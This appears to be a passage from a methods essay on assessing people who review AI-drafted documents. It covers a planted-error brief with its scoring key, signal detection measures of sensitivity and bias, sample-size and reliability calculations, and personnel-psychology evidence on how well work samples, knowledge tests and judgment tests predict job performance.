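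Testers can limit the damage from leaks by holding some items back and introducing a few at each sitting. If candidates catch 80% of the errors in old items and 55% in new ones that were equally difficult in the pilot, the old items have probably leaked. Testers can also write a correct version of every flawed item, so that candidates who rely on a rumour will change figures that are right.

### The $40 million brief as a complete item

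Suppose that the reviewers in this job send the final version to clients themselves, so the tester gives full credit only for a correction. The candidate receives the whole Form 10-Q, and has to find the income statement, which includes these invented figures:

| $ million | Three months to June 30 | Same three months last year | Six months to June 30 | Same six months last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
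| Revenue | 21.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| Gross profit | 8.4 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Net income | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The AI-drafted brief includes this passage:

*Revenue for the second quarter was $40 million, up 11% from $36 million a year earlier. Gross margin rose to 40% from 38%, and net income was $1.5 million.*

The candidate has ten minutes, a calculator and the firm's usual document viewer, and reads these instructions:

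*An AI system drafted this brief from the attached filing. Review it as you would before sending it to a client. Correct anything that is wrong, and note the page of the filing you relied on. Then send the brief, or hold it and say what needs to be settled.*

The instructions are the same for every item, so candidates can't tell from them whether this brief contains an error. Its only mistake is using the wrong period, which makes three numbers wrong. The correct sentence is "Revenue for the second quarter was $21 million, up 5% from $20 million a year earlier." The gross margin is right, because $8.4 million is 40% of $21 million. A candidate who trusts the brief's revenue figure and divides $8.4 million by $40 million will get 21% and may wrongly change the margin.

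The key records whether the candidate found the error, whether the final brief is right, and whether the candidate marked any correct claim as wrong.

| What the candidate does | Found the error | Corrected the brief | Marked a correct claim as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the three numbers to $21 million, 5% and $20 million, and sends the brief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes only $40 million to $21 million, and sends the brief | Yes | No | No |
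| Holds the brief and notes that the revenue covers six months | Yes | No | No |
| Writes "revenue seems high" and sends the brief unchanged | No | No | No |
| Changes the gross margin to 21%, and sends the brief | No | No | Yes |
| Holds the brief without giving a reason | No | No | No |

The experts also have to decide how to score less obvious answers before anyone takes the test. A candidate might keep the numbers but change "the second quarter" to "the first six months". The revenue sentence would then be true, but readers would assume the 40% gross margin also covers six months, and the six-month margin is 39%. Under a reasonable key, this candidate would get credit for finding the error but not for fully correcting the brief, unless the candidate also made clear that the margin is for the quarter.

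The correct version has the same filing, instructions and time limit as the flawed one, but its brief gives the right revenue, growth and comparison. Two accountants check every number in both versions before the pilot. Each candidate gets only one version, chosen at random and mixed in with many other briefs, because one item isn't enough to judge a reviewer. In the correct version, changing a number or holding the brief counts as a false alarm, but rewording a sentence without changing its meaning does not. A candidate who has heard about the six-month figure and halves the revenue without opening the filing will wrongly change $21 million to $10.5 million.

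## Scoring a reviewer: catches, false alarms and the number of items needed

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 AI-drafted briefs, of which 20 contain an error and 80 are correct. Reviewer A catches 16 of the flawed briefs and wrongly flags 8 of the correct ones. Reviewer B catches 18 and wrongly flags 32. B has the higher catch rate, but perhaps only because B flags anything that looks slightly odd. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of sensitivity and response bias.

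### Evidence and a threshold

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) dates the modern theory to the early 1950s. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and later applied it to medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, and that the amount varies. A brief that gives six-month revenue as quarterly revenue may look wrong to a reviewer who remembers the first-quarter figure, and normal to one who doesn't. A correct brief can also look suspicious, for example when a company's revenue really has doubled because it just bought a rival. Flawed briefs look more suspicious on average, but the levels of suspicion for flawed and correct briefs overlap.

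The reviewer flags a brief when the evidence of an error exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more catches and more false alarms. A reviewer can get more catches and fewer false alarms only by getting better at telling briefs with errors from briefs without them, for instance by learning to read column headings.

In the simplest version, the evidence follows a bell curve for both groups, with the same standard deviation. Two formulas then describe the reviewer:

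d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Excel calculates it with NORM.S.INV.

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell the groups apart. Response bias, c, is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two averages. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when the reviewer flags readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

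For Reviewer A, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| False alarm rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 1.53 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.22 | −0.51 |

On these figures, A is better at telling flawed briefs from correct ones, and B catches more only because B flags briefs more readily. If A lowered the threshold for flagging enough to catch 90% of flawed briefs, the formula predicts a false alarm rate of 20%, half of B's.

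A also has the higher percentage of correct decisions here (88% against 66%), but this measure can mislead. In Wixted's example, two people both have a d′ of 2.0, but the one with a neutral threshold averages 84% correct, while the one who says "yes" too readily averages 74%.

### The same reviewers at a 2% error rate

The test had an error rate of 20%. In a job where 2% of briefs contain an error, 1,000 briefs include 20 flawed and 980 correct ones. If the reviewers' rates stay the same, which they may not when errors are rare, the results are:

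| | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Reviewer B | 18 | 2 | 392 | 4% |
| Reviewer A with a lower threshold | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |

B catches two more errors than A but raises 294 more false alarms. B is therefore the better choice only if a missed error is more than 147 times as bad as a false alarm. If a colleague needs ten minutes to clear a false alarm, a missed error would have to cause more than 24 hours of work. At the test's error rate of 20%, B would be the better choice if a missed error were just 12 times as bad.

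Lijo proposes a similar break-even figure for AI tools, the cost per missed defect at which a tool stops saving time. A tester who reports a break-even figure doesn't have to decide what an error costs. A bank and a newsletter can each apply their own cost to the same result and choose different reviewers.

An employer who wants B's catch rate might do better to ask A to flag more readily, since instructions and incentives can shift a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a precedent in medicine. Radiologists discovered that they disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their thresholds differed. They were then told to check every image with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

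### Oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating human oversight of AI this way. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, so researchers should ask what affects overseers' sensitivity and what affects their response bias. They group the possible influences into features of the task, the AI system and the person.

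They also count unfair outputs as errors, which makes ground truth harder to establish. Suppose a system approves loans for men more often than for women because the men in the sample have higher incomes. An overseer who flags this has made a catch if the standard is equal approval rates, but a false alarm if the standard is equal treatment of people with equal incomes. The tester has to choose the standard before calculating d′.

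The proposal is conceptual, but experiments show why the separation is useful. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, such as diagnosing skin lesions or spotting deepfakes. People mostly stuck to their first answer. When advice contradicted it, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice and 66% of the correct advice. An 80% catch rate would be impressive on its own, but combined with a 66% false alarm rate it gives a d′ of only about 0.43.

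Conversely, a mediocre catch rate can hide real sensitivity. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught only 49% of wrong assertions, but their false alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.62, low but clearly above zero.

Other evidence suggests that the threshold depends on the software as well as the person. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with different kinds of AI help. Accuracy was similar in all groups, but people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present (c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than without AI). The researchers found no significant effect on sensitivity (d′). People who knew more about this kind of task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold.

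Participants in that study were looking for themes, not AI errors, so the size of the shift may not carry over to reviewers. If the pattern does carry over, d′ is the more stable measure of a person, because c depends more on the setting. A reviewer's c from a test on one system could then be a poor guide to how readily they will flag outputs from another.

A test without correct items can't detect such shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations on average, whether or not the recommendation came with a detailed account of how the recommending system had supposedly checked it. But as the account became more detailed, one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. A tester who used only flawed items would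 have rated that model as nearly perfect. People may react differently to such accounts than these AI reviewers did.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

A yes-or-no verdict shows only which side of the threshold a brief fell on. Reviewers can give more information by rating each brief, for example from 1 (surely correct) to 4 (surely flawed). Suppose A's ratings were as follows, with 3 and 4 counting as flags in the original test:

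| Rating | Flawed briefs | Correct briefs | Catch rate if this rating or higher counts as a flag | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 24 | 95% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 100% | 100% |

Each row shows what would have happened with a different threshold. Plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a reviewer can't tell flawed briefs from correct ones, the curve is a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it. A perfect reviewer's curve has an area of 1 under it.

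Joining A's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.90. This means that if someone picks one flawed and one correct brief at random, A will have rated the flawed one higher 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Straight lines slightly underestimate the area, and a smooth curve based on A's d′ gives 0.93.

Dong and colleagues applied this method to the teaching experts' agreement ratings and found an area of 0.77. The experts' catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The c is positive partly because only the two lowest ratings counted as catches. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the formulas predict a catch rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 29%.

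Ratings can also test the assumption that the evidence varies equally for flawed and correct outputs. A single pair of rates can't test this assumption, which may well be wrong for reviewers. Suppose half the errors are obvious and the other half give the reviewer no evidence, so the reviewer flags those briefs only as often as correct ones. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the catch rate is 50% plus half of 10%, or 55%, and d′ is 1.41. If the reviewer becomes less strict and flags 40% of correct briefs, the catch rate rises to 70% and d′ falls to 0.78. The reviewer's apparent sensitivity has nearly halved, although only the threshold has changed.

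A's and B's results would fit the same ROC curve if the evidence varied about 2.3 times as much for flawed briefs as for correct ones. The two reviewers would then differ only in their thresholds. A's ratings make this less likely, because they imply about the same spread for both kinds of brief. The ratings also allow a comparison that doesn't assume bell curves. At B's false alarm rate of 40%, A would have caught 95% of the errors, compared with B's 90%, a difference of only one brief.

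Confidence ratings are useful only if they vary with the evidence. In the study of programmers working with a coding agent, participants were almost as confident when they left a defect in place as when they fixed it. If reviewers rate nearly everything they accept as "surely correct", the ratings add little to their verdicts.

A tester could avoid thresholds by showing a flawed and a correct version of each brief side by side and asking which is wrong. The percentage of right answers then measures sensitivity directly. But reviewers would know that one version contains an error, so the test wouldn't measure whether they would suspect one unprompted.

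### How much 20 flawed briefs can show

A's 80% catch rate comes from only 20 flawed briefs, and another 20 might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed rate *p* in *n* items, with *w* = 1.96²/*n*, it is

[*p* + *w*/2 ± √(*w p*(1 − *p*) + *w*²/4)] / (1 + *w*)

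For A's 16 of 20, *w* is 0.192 and the interval runs from 58% to 92%. For B's 18 of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%, so the test can't show that B's true catch rate is higher. The false alarm rates are more precise because there were 80 correct briefs. Their intervals, 5% to 19% for A and 30% to 51% for B, don't overlap.

More items narrow the interval slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many flawed briefs.

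| Flawed briefs | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Experiments often use far fewer items. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people each judged 15 AI answers, seven of which contained planted errors. Someone who caught five of the seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 92%. This uncertainty matters less to an experiment that averages over 24 people than to an employer assessing one person.

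The intervals for d′ are wide too. By a standard approximation, the difference between A's d′ and B's is 0.59, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.7. The difference in c is 0.73, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.3. So 100 briefs are enough to show that B flags more readily than A, but not that A is better at telling flawed briefs from correct ones.

If the true difference in d′ is 0.59, each reviewer would need to check about 700 briefs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Making half of the briefs flawed would reduce this to about 430, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few flawed briefs. That would still take more than 70 hours at ten minutes per brief, and the test would be even less like a job where errors are rare.

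### Perfect scores

A reviewer who catches all 20 errors has a catch rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated without a correction. One common method treats a perfect score as if the reviewer had missed half an error, which changes 20 out of 20 to 19.5 out of 20. Another, the loglinear method, adds 0.5 to the counts of catches and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of flawed and correct items. If the reviewer also raises 8 false alarms on 80 correct items, both methods give a d′ of about 3.24.

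Stanislaw and Todorov report that the loglinear method may be more satisfactory, and that its advocates recommend applying it to everyone, including people without extreme scores. The method would lower A's d′ from 2.12 to 2.05. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* used this approach for doctors who decided whether to refer patients urgently in 24 cases that warranted urgent referral and 24 that did not.

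With either correction, the highest possible score depends on the length of the test. With the first, a perfect reviewer gets a d′ of 3.24 on a test with 5 flawed and 20 correct briefs, and 4.46 on a test four times as long. In *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, a memory study, the maximum ranged from 1.93 to 3.18 depending on the number of trials. Testers should therefore not compare corrected scores from tests of different lengths. If many reviewers get perfect scores, Wixted recommends changing the test, which may be too easy or too short.

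A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about a reviewer's true miss rate. Lijo uses the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) to calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after *k* drafts with no failures. Applied to a reviewer who catches all of 20 errors, it gives a miss rate of up to 14%. To show a catch rate of at least 95%, a reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59 errors, and to show at least 99%, 299 out of 299.

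### Errors that differ in harm and difficulty

The plain catch rate counts a misspelled name and an invented profit equally. A tester can instead weight each error by the harm it would cause, and divide the total weight of the errors caught by the total weight of all errors. Suppose 18 of the 20 errors are minor, with a weight of 1, and two are serious, with a weight of 10, for a total of 38. Two reviewers each catch 16 errors, so both have a plain catch rate of 80%. The one who misses both serious errors gets a weighted score of 16/38, or 42%, while the one who catches both gets 34/38, or 89%.

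However, two briefs now account for more than half of the score. This makes the weighted score about as precise as one based on six or seven equally weighted errors. That figure comes from a common measure, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares (38²/218, or about 6.6). A test that weights serious errors this heavily needs to include more of them.

Difficulty causes a different problem. Success rates on the defects in the coding study ranged from 8% to 75%, so two equally good reviewers could get very different scores if one received harder items. Giving everyone the same items avoids this but makes leaks more damaging. With different but overlapping sets, a tester can estimate difficulty and ability together, using a model such as

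z(chance of flagging) = *b* + d′ × *x* + *u*

where *b* is the reviewer's general readiness to flag, *x* is 1 for a flawed output and 0 for a correct one, and *u* is how suspicious that particular output looks to reviewers in general. A reviewer who misses an error that nearly everyone misses then loses less than one who misses an obvious error.

*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends models of this kind and provides free software for them. The study of doctors' referrals also fitted a regression model to the individual decisions, partly because such a model needs no correction for doctors with no catches or no false alarms. These models need results from many reviewers, so a firm with five reviewers would do better to give them all the same briefs.

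### Reliability and longer tests

The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in one reviewer's score, while reliability describes how consistently the test ranks a group of reviewers. A tester can estimate reliability from a single sitting by splitting the test into halves, each with 10 flawed and 40 correct briefs, calculating every reviewer's d′ on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores.

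This correlation is too low for the full test, because each half is only half as long. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For two halves, *k* is 2 and the formula becomes 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) used for scores from people's written answers. Suppose the two halves of the 100-brief test correlate at 0.50. The formula then predicts these reliabilities:

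| Briefs in the test | Predicted reliability | Time at ten minutes per brief |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 50 | 0.50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 | 0.67 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 200 | 0.80 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 450 | 0.90 | 75 hours |

The correlation of 0.50 is invented, but in general the first additional briefs help a lot and later ones help less. A test of ten full briefs fits into a morning, but with these figures it would rank reviewers little better than chance. Who passes or fails also depends on the cut score.

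The formula assumes that the new items are as good as the old ones and that reviewers don't get tired, which is doubtful after the first day. Shorter items, such as a single paragraph with one page of the filing, would let reviewers make more decisions in the same time. The drawback is that reviewers would no longer have to find the right page themselves.

Reliability also depends on how much the reviewers differ in skill. If they are all about equally good, their ranking will be mostly luck even on a long test. Response bias can also make reliability high. Someone who flags readily will probably do so on both halves of the test, so the catch rate alone can be very consistent while mostly measuring that bias, and it is worth calculating reliability for d′ and c separately.

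### Long documents

Signal detection theory fits best when each item is short and gets a single verdict. A long document contains many claims, and a reviewer can be right about some and wrong about others.

If the tester scores only whether the reviewer flagged the document, a low false alarm rate per claim can become a high rate per document. A reviewer who wrongly marks 2% of correct claims will mark at least one in 64% of investment memos with fifty correct claims. The reviewer can also get credit for a catch by objecting to the wrong claim. Chen and colleagues checked for this by recording whether reviewers who rejected a recommendation named the requirement it broke. Reviewers did so in 98% of catches.

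Scoring each claim separately avoids accidental catches, but the false alarm rate then depends on how the tester divides the text. One false mark among 50 correct claims is a rate of 2%. Splitting the same text into 100 claims lowers the rate to 1% and raises d′ by 0.27, although the reviewer has done nothing differently. Radiologists face the same problem when a scan may show several tumours. Free-response ROC analysis avoids having to count healthy spots by plotting the share of tumours found against the number of false marks per scan. A tester could similarly report the share of errors located and the number of false marks per memo.

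Reviewers may also miss an error without weighing the evidence for it. If they never opened the relevant table, a lower threshold for flagging errors wouldn't help. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding a defect within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of defects in five minutes and 86% in ten. In this model, reviewers miss errors because they stop too soon, and more time increases catches without causing false alarms.

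Lijo's model is limited because it assumes at most one important defect per draft and leaves out false alarms. Real reviewers probably miss errors for both reasons. Recording the time spent and the pages opened would help a tester tell those reasons apart.

Several errors in the same memo provide less evidence than the same number in separate memos, because a reviewer's catches within a memo can be correlated. For example, a reviewer who skips the notes to the accounts will miss every error there. With four errors in each of five memos and a correlation of 0.3 between catches in the same memo, the 20 errors provide only as much evidence as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 10.5 independent ones. A Wilson interval that treats all 20 as independent would therefore be too narrow.

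Dong and colleagues had a similar problem because each of their videos received ten scores. They calculated their interval by repeatedly drawing whole videos at random, not single scores, and got a range of 0.74 to 0.80 for the area under the ROC curve. This interval accounts for differences between videos, but not for the chance that another twelve experts would have done better or worse.

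## What personnel psychology says about the three methods

A reviewer's d′ on a test is useful to an employer only if it predicts how well that reviewer will do at work. For decades, personnel psychologists have compared the test scores of mechanics, clerks, soldiers and many others with measures of their job performance. The large reviews of this research show how well knowledge tests, situational judgment tests and work samples predict job performance, but they don't cover people who check AI output.

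### How researchers obtain and correct a validity coefficient

A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of their performance. Suppose a firm tests its 200 reviewers of financial briefs, asks supervisors to rate their work, and finds a correlation of .31. Researchers often correct such a figure for unreliable ratings and for a restricted range of scores, and both corrections raise it.

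Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and ratings with a lot of random error can't correlate highly with any test. The correction is

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of the ratings)

where the reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. With a reliability of .60, the firm's .31 becomes .40. With .46, which is a recent average for managerial jobs, it becomes .46. A researcher who assumes less reliable ratings therefore gets a higher validity for the test.

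When researchers want to know how useful a test will be, they don't usually correct for errors in the test itself. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) explains that an employer has to make decisions with the actual test scores, errors included.

Range restriction arises because a firm can measure the performance only of people it hired. If it hired the applicants with the highest scores, the employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did, which lowers the correlation. In the extreme case where everyone hired had the same score, the test couldn't predict any of the differences between them. The correction uses *U*, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If the firm hired on this test alone, the formula is

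corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

A *U* of 1.1 raises .40 to .43, and a *U* of 1.5 raises it to .55. A review could therefore report the firm's .31 as .40, .43 or .55, depending on the corrections.

### The estimates from 1998 and 2022

In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of validity coefficients that became a standard reference for people who design hiring tests. In 2022, Sackett and three colleagues published new estimates, many of them much lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the two sets:

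| Test | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Job knowledge | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| SJT, "should" questions | – | .26 | .13 to .39 |
| SJT, "would" questions | – | .26 | .11 to .41 |
| Cognitive ability | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |

The last column shows how much validity still varies between jobs, employers and versions of a test after the corrections. An employer who builds a work-sample test can't count on a validity of .33.

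The estimate for work samples fell mainly because researchers reexamined the underlying studies. The figure of .54 had already appeared in a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter, which didn't list the studies it used. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) found that another influential review had counted written knowledge tests and situational judgment tests as work samples. Some studies had also left out the middle third of employees, which inflates a correlation.

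In other studies, the person who rated an employee's performance had also scored the work sample or knew the result. Six coefficients from these studies averaged .69. Roth and colleagues excluded them from their main estimate, and the remaining studies averaged .26, or .33 after correction for unreliable ratings. The .54 estimate included the same correction, so the correction can't explain the drop to .33.

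### The dispute over range restriction

For cognitive ability, the fall from .51 to .31 is due more to range restriction. Researchers who combine many studies rarely know *U* for each one. They used to average it over the few studies that reported it and apply that average to all the others.

Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results. In the studies that report *U*, an employer generally tested applicants and later measured the performance of those it hired. But about 80% of the studies in these reviews tested people who already had the job, and whom the employer had usually hired on some other basis. Scores usually vary almost as much among such employees as among applicants, so the large correction is wrong. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating *U*.

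Critics say this treats unknown restriction as if it were zero. They point to data in which employees' scores on cognitive tests varied much less than scores in the workforce as a whole, even in studies of people already in the job. Oh, Le and Roth have described conditions under which the restriction in such studies matters. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, for example when the new test correlates above .70 with whatever the employer used for hiring and the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants. They consider it implausible that the average study is like this.

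In *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) also object to comparing an estimate corrected for range restriction with one that isn't. In *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) defend their approach. The dispute is unresolved, which makes small differences between the estimates hard to interpret.

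### Job knowledge ahead of work samples

The 2022 estimates put the validity of knowledge tests at .40 and that of work samples, such as reviewing a flawed brief, at only .33, although a work sample is much closer to the job. Taken at face value, this suggests that an employer could give reviewers a knowledge test instead of planting errors for them to find.

The difference may not be real, because the two estimates come from separate sets of studies with different people and jobs, and validity varies a lot within each set. If the validities vary independently and follow bell curves, a work sample in one randomly chosen setting would be more valid than a knowledge test in another about a third of the time.

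The lack of a correction for range restriction could also explain the gap. Roth and colleagues had too little information to make one, and they warn that this makes it hard to compare work samples with other tests. If work-sample scores varied 25% more among applicants than among employees, the correction would raise the estimate for work samples from .33 to .40. Work samples would then match knowledge tests, unless the estimate for knowledge tests needed raising too.

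Roth and colleagues found only one coefficient from actual applicants, so the .33 figure comes almost entirely from people who already had the job. Employers may already have dismissed the people who couldn't do the work, which would narrow the range of practical skill in particular. However, Fine (2025) gave the same assessment to existing customers and applicants at two large financial institutions and found no significant difference in validity. Because they were consumers rather than employees, this is only indirect evidence about hiring.

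In older research, which method looks best can depend on the criterion the tests are validated against. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes a 1982 review by Robertson and Kandola in which the median validity was .39 for hands-on tests, .40 for tests of job-related information and .28 for tests of decisions in described situations. These medians combine several criteria. When the criterion was proficiency on the job, 69% of the coefficients for hands-on tests reached .40, compared with 27% for information tests.

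Supervisors' ratings are the usual criterion, and they may favour someone who talks knowledgeably about the work over someone who quietly does it well. However, Roth and colleagues found that work samples predicted ratings and objective measures of performance about equally well, with observed averages only .01 apart. Ratings therefore probably don't explain much of the gap.

### Written and hands-on tests for the same people

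The US military gave written and hands-on tests to the same people in its Job Performance Measurement project, which began in the early 1980s. The project followed a scoring error in the military's enlistment test. Nearly 50% of the people who enlisted between 1976 and 1980 turned out to be in a low-scoring category that was supposed to make up about 20%. Congress and the Department of Defense wanted to know whether the enlistment test predicted how well people did their jobs.

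To answer this, the project's designers needed a good measure of performance, and they chose a hands-on test as the standard for judging all other measures, according to the National Research Council's *Improving Job Performance Criteria for Selection Tests* (1991). Examiners watched people carry out tasks from their own jobs and scored each step as right or wrong. The participants were in their first tour of duty and had at least six months' experience in the job.

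In 16 sets of results from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, scores on written job-knowledge tests had an average correlation of .47 with hands-on test scores, with a range of .35 to .61. The National Research Council calculates that correcting for unreliability in both tests would raise the correlation for machinist's mates in the engine room from .43 to about .55. So even without measurement error, some people who knew more about the job would do it less well than others who knew less.

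For nine Army jobs, the same hands-on scores can be compared with several other measures. These are averages of the uncorrected correlations:

| Measure | Average correlation with hands-on score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of job knowledge | .45 | .35 to .57 |
| Written test of what training school taught | .35 | .14 to .58 |
| General aptitude test | .25 | .13 to .35 |
| Ratings of job performance | .25 | .18 to .28 |

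The test of job knowledge had a higher correlation than the test of training-school content in seven of the nine jobs. The correlations were .47 and .23 for tank crewmen, and .37 and .14 for military police. The job-knowledge tests could include things people learn only at work, while the school tests were limited to topics taught in class.

A general AI-literacy test such as GLAT doesn't cover the reviewer's job. It is more like the Army's test of school content, and possibly even further from the job. The .40 for job knowledge is therefore a poor estimate of how well an AI-literacy test would predict whether reviewers catch errors.

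The Army's figures also show that supervisors' ratings correlate only weakly with hands-on skill. If ratings of reviewers are as weakly related to the errors they catch, a good work sample could have a low validity coefficient because the ratings are a poor criterion. The Army ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since supervisors may also consider effort, discipline and leadership, which a short hands-on test doesn't measure.

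The Air Force tested 1,491 people in eight jobs and added an interview test, in which people explained step by step how they would do a task and could point to the tools. Laue, Teachout and Harville (1992), in *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance*, report these average correlations with hands-on scores, corrected for range restriction:

| Measure | Average correlation | Jobs |
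|---|---|---|
| Interview test | .73 | 8 |
| Written job-knowledge test | .59 | 4 |
| Final grade in technical training | .40 | 8 |
| Supervisors' ratings, three kinds | .25 to .33 | 8 |

The interview result suggests a compromise for testing reviewers. A tester could give candidates a brief and a filing and ask them to explain how they would check it, without listing the options. This might predict performance better than a multiple-choice quiz. But the correlation of .73 may be too high, because the interview and hands-on tests took place in the same session. An examiner who had just watched someone succeed at one task might rate the next explanation more generously.

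None of the measures reached .90, the researchers' first requirement for replacing the hands-on test. Laue and colleagues suggest combining cheaper tests with a short hands-on test of the tasks the cheaper tests can't cover. For reviewers, those tasks would include noticing an error that nobody has pointed out. The full procedure was expensive, and most participants were tested individually for four to eight hours.

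### Signs and samples

In 1968, Wernimont and Campbell distinguished between using tests as signs and as samples. A sign indicates an underlying quality that should lead to good performance, such as intelligence or conscientiousness. A sample is a piece of the relevant behaviour. Wernimont and Campbell thought employers relied too much on signs, and recommended looking for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's past work, or using a work sample if there were none.

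A reviewer's score on a general reasoning test is a sign. So is a high score on an AI-literacy test, if an employer takes it to mean that the person will be careful with AI output. A set of briefs with known errors is a sample. Questions about how to read a Form 10-Q are in between, because they sample the knowledge the job requires but leave out the search for errors. A situational judgment test samples decisions about problems someone else has already described.

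The 2022 estimates broadly support samples. Job-specific methods, including structured interviews, job-knowledge tests and work samples, have higher validity on average than general tests of ability or personality. The result for job knowledge is also less of a problem for samples, because knowledge tests, like work samples, draw their content from the job. Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of only .13 between work samples and situational judgment tests, but they had just three coefficients. If this correlation is typical, the two methods mostly measure different things, and neither can replace the other.

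Smith describes a study by Campion (1972) in which maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company were tested on four tasks from their job, including installing pulleys and repairing a gearbox. They also took written tests of mechanical comprehension and general ability. Their scores on the hands-on tasks correlated with supervisors' ratings of how they used tools, how accurately they worked and how good they were overall. None of the written tests had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings.

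But a test can closely resemble the job and still fail to predict performance. Inskeep (1971) timed sewing-machine operators as they aligned pieces of cloth, threaded needles and sewed along a pattern. The times correlated −.02, −.06 and −.08 with the operators' piecework earnings. Faster workers should earn more, so negative correlations were expected, but these are practically zero. Earnings may have depended more on keeping up the pace all day than on doing a short task quickly. A test of reviewers could fail in a similar way if it gave them three short briefs in a quiet room and the job required sixty a week.

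### What the coefficients mean for decisions

An employer or certifying body doesn't use a correlation directly. It decides who passes. If test scores and job performance follow the usual bell curve and the top half on the test pass, the share of those people who are above average on the job is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A certifying body may care more about how many poor reviewers it passes, so the table also gives the share of passing candidates who are in the worst fifth on the job:

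| Validity | Above average on the job | In the worst fifth on the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than chance) | 50% | 20% |
| .26 (SJT) | 58% | 14% |
| .33 (work sample) | 61% | 13% |
| .40 (job knowledge) | 63% | 11% |
| .54 (work sample, 1998 estimate) | 68% | 8% |

The difference between .33 and .40 amounts to about two more above-average people in every 100 who pass. That is small enough for cost or fairness to decide between the tests. The fall from .54 to .33 matters more, because it means about seven fewer above-average people in every 100 who pass. With any of these tests, more than 30 of the 100 will be below average on the job.

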